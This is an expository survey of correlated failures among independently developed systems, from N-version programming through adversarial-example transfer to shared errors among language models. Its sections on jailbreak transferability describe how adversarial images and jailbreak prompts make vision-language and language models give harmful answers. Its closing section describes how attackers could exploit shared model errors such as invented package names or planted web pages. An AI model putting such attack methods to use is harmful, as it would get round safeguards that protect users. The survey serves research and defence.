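Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and three former students objected to Knight and Leveson's experiment. They argued that it had measured the quality of a casual classroom exercise, that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. They also cited their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which teams wrote six versions in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

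Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that students had tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests, and that the resulting programs were more reliable than those from the earlier Los Angeles experiments that had published failure rates. The six-language study had not tested independence. Counting identical faults is no substitute, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also argued that the study's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms in such detail that it left less room for diversity than their own specification did.

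Mark Joseph, one of the former students, disputed how Knight and Leveson counted failures. They counted a system of several versions as failing whenever a majority of the versions failed, but he held that it gives a wrong result only if a majority make the same error. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that can't produce an answer has also failed. The right definition depends on how the system is used. A railway can turn its signals red when the versions disagree, but an aircraft may have no safe way to stop.

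Neither side had data showing that stricter development methods reduce coincident failures. The best evidence against the critics is a NASA experiment with 20 versions, which Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, the experiment used a development method close to the one used in Los Angeles, and its results were also inconsistent with independent failures. John Kelly, one of the critics, co-wrote the paper. Knight and Leveson claimed only that the assumption of independence had failed for one small program, and they advised against relying on that assumption where lives are at stake.

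### From programmers to trained models

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They made 69 attempts using combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 passed the acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. Most of the failures came from two of the fifteen conditions, where many programs computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles differ when the smallest one touches only two of the points.

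Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but this drop overstates how much voting helped against the shared mistake, because one bad program caused more than half of the failures among single programs and voting easily removes an outlier. The share that failed at least once was 44% for single programs and 32% for groups of three, and the groups that failed did so on about 416 inputs each on average.

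Eckhardt and Lee's central assumption, that some inputs are harder than others, clearly applies to models. The students of the 1980s also made mistakes with the geometry in this specification, though they shared no training data with the agents. Eckhardt and Lee's assumption that the teams work independently is much less safe for models, which may share training text and ancestry. Ghanem adds that vendors evaluate their models on common test suites.

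Such links add a term to the formula. If c(x) is the amount by which the chance of joint failure on input x exceeds θ(x)², then

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ) + E[c(x)].

Eckhardt and Lee set c(x) to zero. Suppose instead that, in the earlier example, shared training text makes the two models succeed or fail together on every hard input. Both then fail with probability 0.01, which is a hundred times the probability if their failures were independent, rather than ten times.

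The two added terms are hard to separate in real data. Knight and Leveson's test treats every input as equally hard, so it can detect an excess of joint failures but not identify the source. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* uses a similar baseline. On average, the share of program pairs that failed together significantly more often than this baseline predicts was 66% on ordinary inputs and 72% on boundary cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

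*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) proposes a way to allow for task difficulty. For each pair of models, it estimates how hard a task is from the failure rate of all the other models, and counts only the joint failures beyond what that difficulty would produce. This works well for a link between two models, such as one having learned from the other's output, but less well for a mistake that all the models picked up from the same text, because the other models then fail too and the task looks hard. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) likewise notes that models may agree on which cases are hard because of the data or how people build the models.

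The 1980s studies also count two versions as failing together even if their wrong answers differ. With invented package names, a failure counts as shared only if the models invent the same name, which is stronger evidence of a common cause than merely failing on the same prompt. Researchers who study language models therefore also measure how often models choose the same wrong answer.

Finally, Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random from normal use, whereas an attacker chooses them. In the example, if an attacker can recognise the hard tenth of inputs and sends only those, two independently developed versions fail together on 1% of attempts instead of 0.1%.

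## Altered images that fool separately trained classifiers

An attacker who wants several image classifiers to fail at once can alter pictures to fool them, instead of searching for pictures that are already hard to classify. Image classifiers are programs that learn from labelled examples to name what a picture shows. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong answer. They always found one, usually too small for a person to notice, and called the altered pictures *adversarial examples*.

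Szegedy and colleagues tested whether such a change also fools networks it was not made for. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on one half and a third network on the other. They then altered test images to fool the first network and gave them to all three. The table shows the share of these images that each network got wrong.

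| Change to the test images | First network | Different layer sizes, same training images | Same layer sizes, different training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools the first network | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of about that size | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| The same change, enlarged | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of the enlarged size | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest change is only just enough to fool the first network, which may be why it seldom fooled the third. The enlarged change, about 0.1 on a scale where pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, fooled the third network 43% of the time, although the first and third networks shared no training images. In the other direction, from the third network to the first, the rate was 27%.

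These were small networks with an easy task, so the percentages can't be used to predict rates in other systems. But the results show that networks trained on separate data can still fail on the same pictures. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, a picture that transfers has a high θ for networks of this kind, even though a person would find it easy.

### Attacks without access to the target

Szegedy and colleagues used each network's internal parameters to compute the changes. Transfer weakens the protection a company might get from keeping its parameters secret, because an attacker can prepare altered inputs on a different model and then send them to the company's model.

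*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that inputs altered to fool one model can also fool another, whether the two were built with the same technique or with different ones, such as a neural network and a decision tree. It also described attacks on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. It advised operators to check that inputs look like the data the system expects, much as web developers check text before passing it to a database.

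### A training set that looks mislabelled

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) built their own training data to test whether the image changes that fool a network are accidents of that network or real patterns in the data.

They define a *feature* as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as how furry the image looks. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, meaning that the average E[y·f(x)] is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an adversary has made the most damaging permitted change to every image. A useful feature that fails this second test is *non-robust*. It helps classify ordinary images, but a tiny change can make it point to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does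 not favor robust features.

For the main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then chose a new class for each training image, altered the image slightly until the network assigned it to that class, and replaced the original label with the new one. They chose the new class at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, such as assigning every bird to the cat class. To a person, the results looked like normal photographs with wrong labels.

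Finally, they trained a new network on the altered set alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They repeated the experiment with a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
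| Altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule gives the clearest evidence because it gives all training images of one class, such as birds, the same wrong label, such as cat. A network that learned from the visible content would therefore label ordinary birds as cats and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned largely from the faint changes. Changes designed to fool one network had taught another to recognise real cats, which is possible only if similar faint patterns occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

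This would explain why altered images transfer between classifiers. Two networks that learn from similar photographs will rely on many of the same fragile patterns. An attacker who adds the faint pattern for "cat" to a picture of a bird pushes both networks towards answering "cat".

Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation by training five network designs on the mislabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples. This matches what the explanation predicts, though five designs are a small sample.

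### Objections and later tests

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the altered images also contained faint traces of features that people can see. A simple classifier restricted to robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images after training on the randomly labelled set, so such traces explain at least part of that result. After training on the set with the fixed rule, it scored 6.8%, worse than guessing, and Goh concluded that the fixed-rule result stands.

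Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples do not depend on shared patterns. Nakkiran made altered images that fool one network but not a group of ten others, and compared them with images altered in the standard way.

| | Standard alteration | Nakkiran's alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network it was made for | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
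| Accuracy of a network trained on the mislabelled images | 23.7% | 2.5% |

A tester with access only to the first network would see almost the same attack success rate for both kinds of image, although one kind transfers about half the time and the other hardly ever. In the repeat of the fixed-rule experiment (last row), images that did not transfer also taught a new network nothing useful about ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between such features and transfer. The evidence supports that link, but Nakkiran's 23.7% for standard alterations, made with different attack settings, is well below the original 43.7%, so the size of the effect depends on how the researchers alter the images.

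Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the original experiment and then measured how common each kind of example is. They attacked one network and tested the altered images on four others that differed only in their random starting weights. Many of the smallest successful changes fooled only the network under attack, while larger changes mostly exploited patterns that all the networks used.

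They also flipped, cropped or slightly rotated the adversarial examples. The network still gave the attacker's answer 95% of the time with standard examples, but returned to the correct answer 86% of the time with examples designed not to transfer. A tester with only one model could therefore use such edits to guess which failures other models share, but only if that model was trained with the same kinds of edit.

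Shared data may not be enough to make networks rely on the same fragile patterns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built images that carried mainly the non-robust features of an ordinary classifier, and trained networks on them using several methods. On one dataset, a network trained with labels kept 65% of its normal accuracy, while a diffusion model, which learns without labels by removing noise from images, kept only 14%. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods. The fragile patterns seem to be shortcuts for a particular kind of training. Two developers who use the same data but train differently may therefore share fewer failures than Ilyas and colleagues' account suggests.

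The patterns may be meaningful to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many belong to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers.

If fragile patterns in the data cause shared failures, removing those patterns should help. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set from the features of an attack-resistant network and reported that ordinary training on it produced a much more resistant network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this with a stronger attack, the new network correctly classified only 2.0% of the altered images, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly to resist attacks. They found that the cleaned images still contained fragile patterns.

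### Boundaries, architecture and internal geometry

An older explanation is that different models have similar *decision boundaries*, the surfaces that separate the inputs a classifier assigns to different classes. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured these boundaries and found that they lie very close together even in models of different types, so a change that carries a picture across one model's boundary will often carry it across another's. The examples that transferred between two MNIST networks spanned a space of 25 dimensions, so many different changes could fool both.

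*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) points out that general similarity between models does not determine whether a particular altered picture transfers. The picture transfers if the second model has a boundary between the original and the altered version, and two models with similar boundaries overall may still differ at that spot. The boundary account is also compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues, since it describes where models agree but not why. Common patterns in the data are one possible reason.

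A network's architecture, the design of its layers and connections, also affects how well attacks transfer. Wu and colleagues found in 2018 that attacks transfer more between models with similar architectures, according to *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020). *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) links transfer to how similar the most harmful changes to an input are for two models, and to the complexity of the target model. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that an attacker needs more distinct changes to break a group of digit classifiers when the classifiers differ in architecture as well as training.

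A more recent theory explains adversarial examples by how networks represent features of the data. Networks often represent more features than they have internal dimensions, which is called *superposition*. The features then have to overlap, so activating one slightly activates others, and an attacker can exploit this interference. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) concludes from three experiments that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples.

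Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the same idea to predict when attacks transfer. They trained small networks on artificial data and controlled which features tended to occur together. When features occurred independently, each network arranged them differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When features occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When a single pattern linked all the features, the networks arranged them almost identically and 98% transferred. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, so the structure of the data alone produced the change in transfer rates.

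Real images are far less regular than this, but Stevinson and colleagues found similar interference patterns in image classifiers trained from different starting weights. They claim only that superposition is enough to cause the weakness, and other causes may matter more in large networks.

### Images that did not carry over between vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 of them, all with openly available weights. They altered images to act as *jailbreaks*, inputs that make a model give harmful answers it should refuse. The images always worked on the models they were made for and almost never on any other. Making one image that worked on eight models at once did not help it work on a ninth. Images also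 did not transfer better between models that shared a vision component or a language model. Researchers had good reason to expect transfer, because altered images had transferred between classifiers and some text jailbreaks had transferred between language models.

Only nearly identical models shared the weakness. When models had the same components and starting weights but some had seen additional training data, an image made for one model raised the score for harmful answers on the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made for. Further training on the same data also weakened the effect. An image made for a model after one pass through its training data had little effect on that model after three passes. Strong transfer required an image made for eight close relatives of the target model.

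Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they do not claim such attacks are impossible. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) reports the same lack of transfer for a different design, in which one network processes images and text together from the start.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose an explanation based on two networks that give the same output for every input but use different internal coordinates. The first computes w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x and w is a set of weights. The second represents the input as Q⁻¹φ(x) and uses the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix, so its output is also w·φ(x). Any change to x therefore changes both outputs equally. But a change δ made directly to the internal representation shifts the first output by w·δ and the second by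 w·(Qδ), which is usually different.

If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the attack that works best on the first network has an average effect of zero on the second, with a standard deviation of 1/√H times its effect on the first. For a language model with 4,096 internal dimensions, 1/√H is about 1.6%.

Many vision-language models have a connector that translates the vision component's output into the language model's internal format. Gupta and colleagues argue that an image therefore acts on the language model more like an internal change than like ordinary input. Their experiments fit this view. Text attacks made for two vision-language models succeeded at rates from 0% to 100% on other models in the same family, where image attacks had failed. Internal changes did not transfer between independently developed language models, but did transfer between versions of one model that had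 received different further training and had very similar internal representations. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is a simplification, because real networks differ by more than a rotation.

Other results suggest that the failures to transfer depended partly on the attacks. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025), which used a different kind of image attack, found notably more transfer between models with similar vision components. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) report images that transfer well between models, and attribute the earlier failures to attacks fitted too closely to a single model. Such overfitting can't be the whole reason, since Schaeffer and colleagues also failed to achieve transfer when they attacked eight models at once. A failed attempt at transfer doesn't rule out shared failures that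 a better method may find.

### Similar language models share more jailbreaks

For text, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) studied 20 language models from three families. The researchers gave every model the same 10,329 jailbreak prompts and sampled ten answers to each. Separately, they measured how similarly two models represent harmless instructions. For each of 10,000 instructions, they listed the 100 others that each model represents most similarly to it, then calculated the Jaccard similarity between the two models' lists.

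The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted whether it would work on the other. Prediction was never weak between very similar models, but it was also strong between some dissimilar ones, so a low similarity score is not evidence of safety. Even models trained in the same way can break on different jailbreaks.

Angell and colleagues then tested whether similarity causes transfer. They used *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. They trained only on the teacher's answers to harmless prompts. The two models became more similar, and jailbreaks that worked on the distilled model became more likely to work on the teacher. A developer who trains a model on another company's outputs may therefore give it more weaknesses in common with the other company's model, even after removing every harmful example.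 The experiment covered three pairs of open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in the largest commercial models is unknown.

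## Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Shared mistakes can do harm even without an attacker. If all the employers in a town screen applicants with the same software, an applicant it wrongly rejects gets no interview at any of them. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) analyse *algorithmic monoculture*, where many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop of near-identical plants.

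In their model, two firms each hire one person. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates itself, or it can use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice. That firm would do better with a separate, equally accurate ranking, because when two such rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate is on average better than its runner-up.

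Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can make both firms worse off. They assume the condition just described and also that the firm choosing second does better when its rival ranks less accurately. Under these conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the firms' own rankings and that each firm gains by adopting, whatever its rival does. Yet both firms would hire better people on average if neither used it. The harm disappears if the algorithm is nearly perfect, since the firms then hire the two best candidates. It may also be small in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

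### People whom every system misjudges

Average quality does not show whether every model fails the same people. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues measured this directly in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023). They used stored results from commercial services that judge whether a text is positive or negative, recognise emotions in faces or recognise spoken commands. For each task, they compared three services from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, using eleven datasets in total. They call an input that all three services get wrong a *systemic failure*.

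For one dataset per task, the table compares the observed share of systemic failures with the share expected if the services failed independently.

| Dataset | Error rates of the three services | All wrong, if independent | All wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT (spoken commands) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| RAFDB (emotions in faces) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| WAIMAI (positive or negative text) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

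On all eleven datasets, systemic failures were more common than they would have been if the services' errors were independent. They were often about half as common as the best service's errors, so both competitors also failed on roughly half of the inputs that the best service got wrong.

Part of the excess arises because some inputs are harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs. But to explain the data by difficulty alone, Toups and colleagues had to assume that about a quarter of inputs were roughly three and a half times as hard as average, which they consider extreme. Human labellers disagreed more often about the faces that all three services misread, but the services also misread some faces on which nearly all the labellers agreed.

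Replacing models with people would not necessarily reduce shared errors. On 656 pictures of skin lesions, two dermatologists' results overlapped more than those of two diagnostic models, but only the models' overlap depended on skin tone. The models were both wrong 8.2 percentage points more often than expected on the darkest skin and 1.5 points less often on the lightest.

Toups and colleagues also checked whether people benefit when one service improves. They looked at every case between 2020 and 2022 in which a service's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point from one year to the next. On average, systemic failures made up 27% of the errors the service could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct. Amazon's service, for example, became more accurate on WAIMAI between 2020 and 2021. It corrected 78 systemic failures but made new errors on 78 other inputs that both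 competitors already got wrong. An audit of Amazon's service alone would have shown the improvement, but not that the number of systemic failures was unchanged.

### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

Toups and colleagues count a systemic failure even if the services give three different wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models give the same wrong answer. They used data from two public leaderboards that store every model's answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they calculated how often both chose the same option on the questions that both got wrong.

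| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Same wrong answer, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

The last column is calculated as if a model that misses the right answer picks one of the wrong options at random. Helm's questions have three wrong options, so two models would agree one time in three when both are wrong. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine, so the models would agree one time in nine. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than random choice would predict.

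Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so models should agree more often than random choice would predict. People who sat the same test would probably agree in their errors too. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these differences and found that language models agree more in their errors if they come from the same company, have the same architecture, are similar in size or are more accurate. On Helm, the fitted agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies is 60%. If both are one standard deviation more accurate, it rises to about 74%, while having the same developer adds only 2 points. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy adds 5 points, less than having the same developer (7 points) or the same architecture (8 points).

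A company's name may reveal little about how independent its model is. On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the two, but such close agreement is hard to explain without some connection. A customer who bought both for variety would have gained almost nothing.

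Models can also agree on a "wrong" answer because the test itself is wrong. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, the test behind the Hugging Face figures, and found 160 questions that all of them got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same option. Six of the seven had a wrong answer in the key or more than one right option. More accurate models make fewer genuine errors, so faulty questions account for more of their "wrong" answers, and this alone would raise their agreement. Nobody has calculated how much of the trend this explains. Bradley regards such questions as exceptional, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) supports that view on another task. It asked small models to estimate quantities and found that they erred on the same items in the same direction. Removing the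 5.5% of items with a suspect answer changed the average error per item by only 5.3%.

In Kim and colleagues' third dataset, 20 models rated how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, giving 1,800 combinations. These ratings have no wrong option to agree on, so the researchers subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the fitted correlation was about 0.65. This figure is not comparable with the 42% and 60% above. It is also probably somewhat too high, because any peculiarity in the human rating subtracted from both models' ratings makes the models look more alike.

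In a simulated job market based on the models' ratings, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model, 75% would get none. Using different models therefore leaves far fewer people without an interview than using a single model, but far more than independent decisions would. Some of the 20% may be poor candidates for that job, whom careful human recruiters would also turn down.

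### Correcting agreement for accuracy and chance

Kim and colleagues count only the questions that both models got wrong. This avoids the common mistake of treating overall agreement as a sign of shared errors. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right, even if their errors are unrelated. However, the measure does not show how often both models are wrong. Two models that were both wrong on only three questions in a thousand, but gave the same wrong answer each time, would score 100%.

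Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that uses every question and subtracts the agreement to be expected from accuracy and chance. They call it CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement on one question is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. To calculate it, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. The formula uses the average over all questions. If only the final answers are available, each model's chosen option counts as having probability 1, so observed agreement is the share of questions on which the models give the same answer.

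The expected agreement is that of two unrelated models with the same accuracies. If the models are right with average probabilities a and b, and every question has n options, it equals

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) ÷ (n − 1).

The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and pick the same one of the n − 1 wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means they always agree. The table applies the formula to three invented pairs of models on questions with four options.

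| Accuracy of each model | Same answer | Expected | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.3% | 81.3% | 0 |
| 50% | 81.3% | 33.3% | 0.72 |
| 90% | 95.0% | 81.3% | 0.73 |

The top two pairs agree equally often, but accuracy accounts for all of the agreement in one pair and less than half in the other. The bottom two pairs have almost the same CAPA, although their raw agreement differs by 14 points.

*Error consistency*, an older measure with the same structure, records only whether each answer is right or wrong. Two models that are always wrong get its highest score even if their wrong answers differ. CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement, so it is better suited to failures such as invented package names.

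Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference in practice. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), who work for a marketing company, studied product recommendations in *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses*. They examined 7,763 cases in which neither an OpenAI model nor an Anthropic model recommended a particular brand, and sorted the reasons into three groups: the brand never came up in the model's searches or answer, it came up in the searches but not in the answer, or the answer mentioned it without recommending it. The two models' reasons fell into the same group 95.1% of the time. But in most cases the brand had never come up, so chance alone would have produced 93.0% agreement, and the corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa, a relative of CAPA) was only 0.29.

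Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Like Kim and colleagues, they treat all wrong options as equally attractive, so tempting options and errors in the answer key raise CAPA. They checked whether question difficulty explains the trend and found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions. A quite different architecture did not seem enough to avoid it.

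### Whether adding models helps

The models in both studies date from early 2025 or before. Several studies from 2026 tested newer models to see whether a second, third or ninth model makes up for the failures of the first.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested nine models on 2,005 decisions from cancer care. All nine failed on 845 of them (42.1%). The best single model was right on 34.2%. If the right answer were always chosen whenever at least one model gave it, adding a second model would have raised this to 45.3% and a third to 50.7%. The other six together would have added only 7.2 percentage points.

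The 42.1% figure combines two different tests. On 1,586 decisions based on treatment guidelines, all nine models failed 35.7% of the time. Multiplying their error rates gives about 4%, so they failed together roughly eight times as often as independent models would. On the other 419 decisions, which came from published case reports, all nine failed 66.4% of the time. These decisions were graded against what the doctor in the report had done. Journals tend to publish unusual cases, so a model that recommended standard treatment could be marked wrong. The guideline figure is better evidence of a common weakness, but it counts only whether each model was right, so it does not show that the models made the same mistake. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro committed to unsafe decisions three to five times as often as the more cautious models.

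Multiple-choice tests can hide joint failures. When Chen gave models graduate-level science questions without answer options, the share that every model got wrong rose to 12.7%. One likely reason is that a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so at least one model in a large group will usually guess correctly. That model knows no more than the others, and a voting system has no basis for selecting its answer.

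Real systems have no perfect way of choosing among models' answers, and many take a majority vote. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) formed all 31,900 possible groups of two, three or four from 30 models and compared each group's vote with its best member on 356 questions from MMLU-Pro. In every group, some member correctly answered a question that the best member missed, but the vote beat the best member in only 1.27% of groups. That figure understates how well voting works, because the study counted ties as wrong. Under this rule, the vote of two models can never beat the better one, and the vote of four seldom beats the best. Groups of three are the fair test, and the vote beat the best member in 9.98% of them.

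Even this comparison favours the single model, because it chooses the best member by its results on the same questions used to test it. When Donghwan Kim chose the best member on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, as a customer would have to, the vote won in 18.71% of groups of three and lost or tied in the rest. After adjusting for the members' accuracy, voting generally did worse the more often the members were wrong together.

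Combining the answers of larger groups of good models still adds little accuracy. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of bioengineering knowledge, the best model was right on 90.0% of 359 questions. A vote of the top three scored the same, and votes of the top five and top seven reached 91.1%, a gain of four questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examined a panel of nine models from seven families that judged how the two texts in each pair were related. The panel's judgments held about as much information as those of two independent judges, and the panel hardly did better than its best member.

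Models that grade other models tend to accept mistakes they would make themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models passed 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% from a Llama model, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate.

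### A second reviewer from another company

A second model looks more useful for checking existing work than for answering the same question. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text and had several models review them. Two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their findings (measured by Jaccard similarity), while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. When each piece was reviewed twice, two different models found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the model that had written the material.

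The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model was no better than the original. The records also have flaws. Song, the sole author, excluded one set of same-model reviews because a script contained most of its findings word for word, and could not verify the rest against raw output.

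A model from another company may make much the same errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave four models 300 claims, with the same evidence for each claim. The models could call a claim supported or refuted, or call the evidence conflicting or insufficient. The most similar pair was a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google. Their error consistency was 0.78, compared with 0.52 between the same Qwen model and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Qwen and Gemma pair were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115.

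The errors that the two larger models shared came mostly from caution. The larger Qwen model wrongly answered "not enough information" 113 times and made only 28 other errors, so at least 87 of the 115 shared errors must have involved that answer. In one example, both models declined to confirm that two named men had gone to prison because the evidence described the men and the sentence without giving their names. The smaller model accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had. Pavlíček and colleagues had developed the instructions with the smaller model and ran all the models in compressed form without step-by-step reasoning, so the similarity might shrink under other conditions. Choosing a second model by its maker is still risky. When Gemma instead of Qwen checked the larger Qwen model's findings, the resulting verdicts were no more independent of that model's own.

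Chen's larger comparison suggests that errors are usually slightly more correlated between models from the same maker than between models from different makers. Among 15 models on a mixture of tests, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

### When a common wrong answer is worth exploiting

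An outsider can exploit a shared wrong answer only if someone triggers it in real use and the outsider profits from the result. Most of the errors in these studies don't meet both conditions. For example, nobody profits when 60 models choose the same wrong option on a chemistry question. A shared error about cancer treatment could do far more harm than a malicious software package, but an outsider could rarely make money from it.

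Invented package names pass both tests, but an attacker can exploit several models with one package only if they all invent exactly the same name. If five models each invented a different name for the same task, the attacker would need five packages.

When models act as a check, they can fail together without giving the same wrong answer. Someone who wants faulty code or a false claim to pass only needs every reviewer to miss it. In Song's experiment, even the mixed pair missed 43% of the planted errors. An attacker can also trigger such a failure at will by submitting the material, and can test it on the same public models beforehand. However, the planted errors were ordinary defects, and an attacker would need one that is both missed and useful.

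Hiring and shopping lie in between. An applicant could benefit from a phrase that most screening models overrate, but not from errors that make them underrate people, and Kim and colleagues' correlation includes both kinds of error. A seller would benefit if several assistants recommended its brand without good reason. Jack and colleagues found that the OpenAI and Anthropic models had about a third of their recommended brands in common (a Jaccard similarity of 0.35), compared with 0.50 to 0.61 for repeated runs of one model. Of the brands the Anthropic models recommended, 43% to 52% did not appear in their search results, compared with 8% to 29% for the OpenAI models. A seller who planted favourable web pages for the assistants to find might therefore influence one company's models more than the other's.

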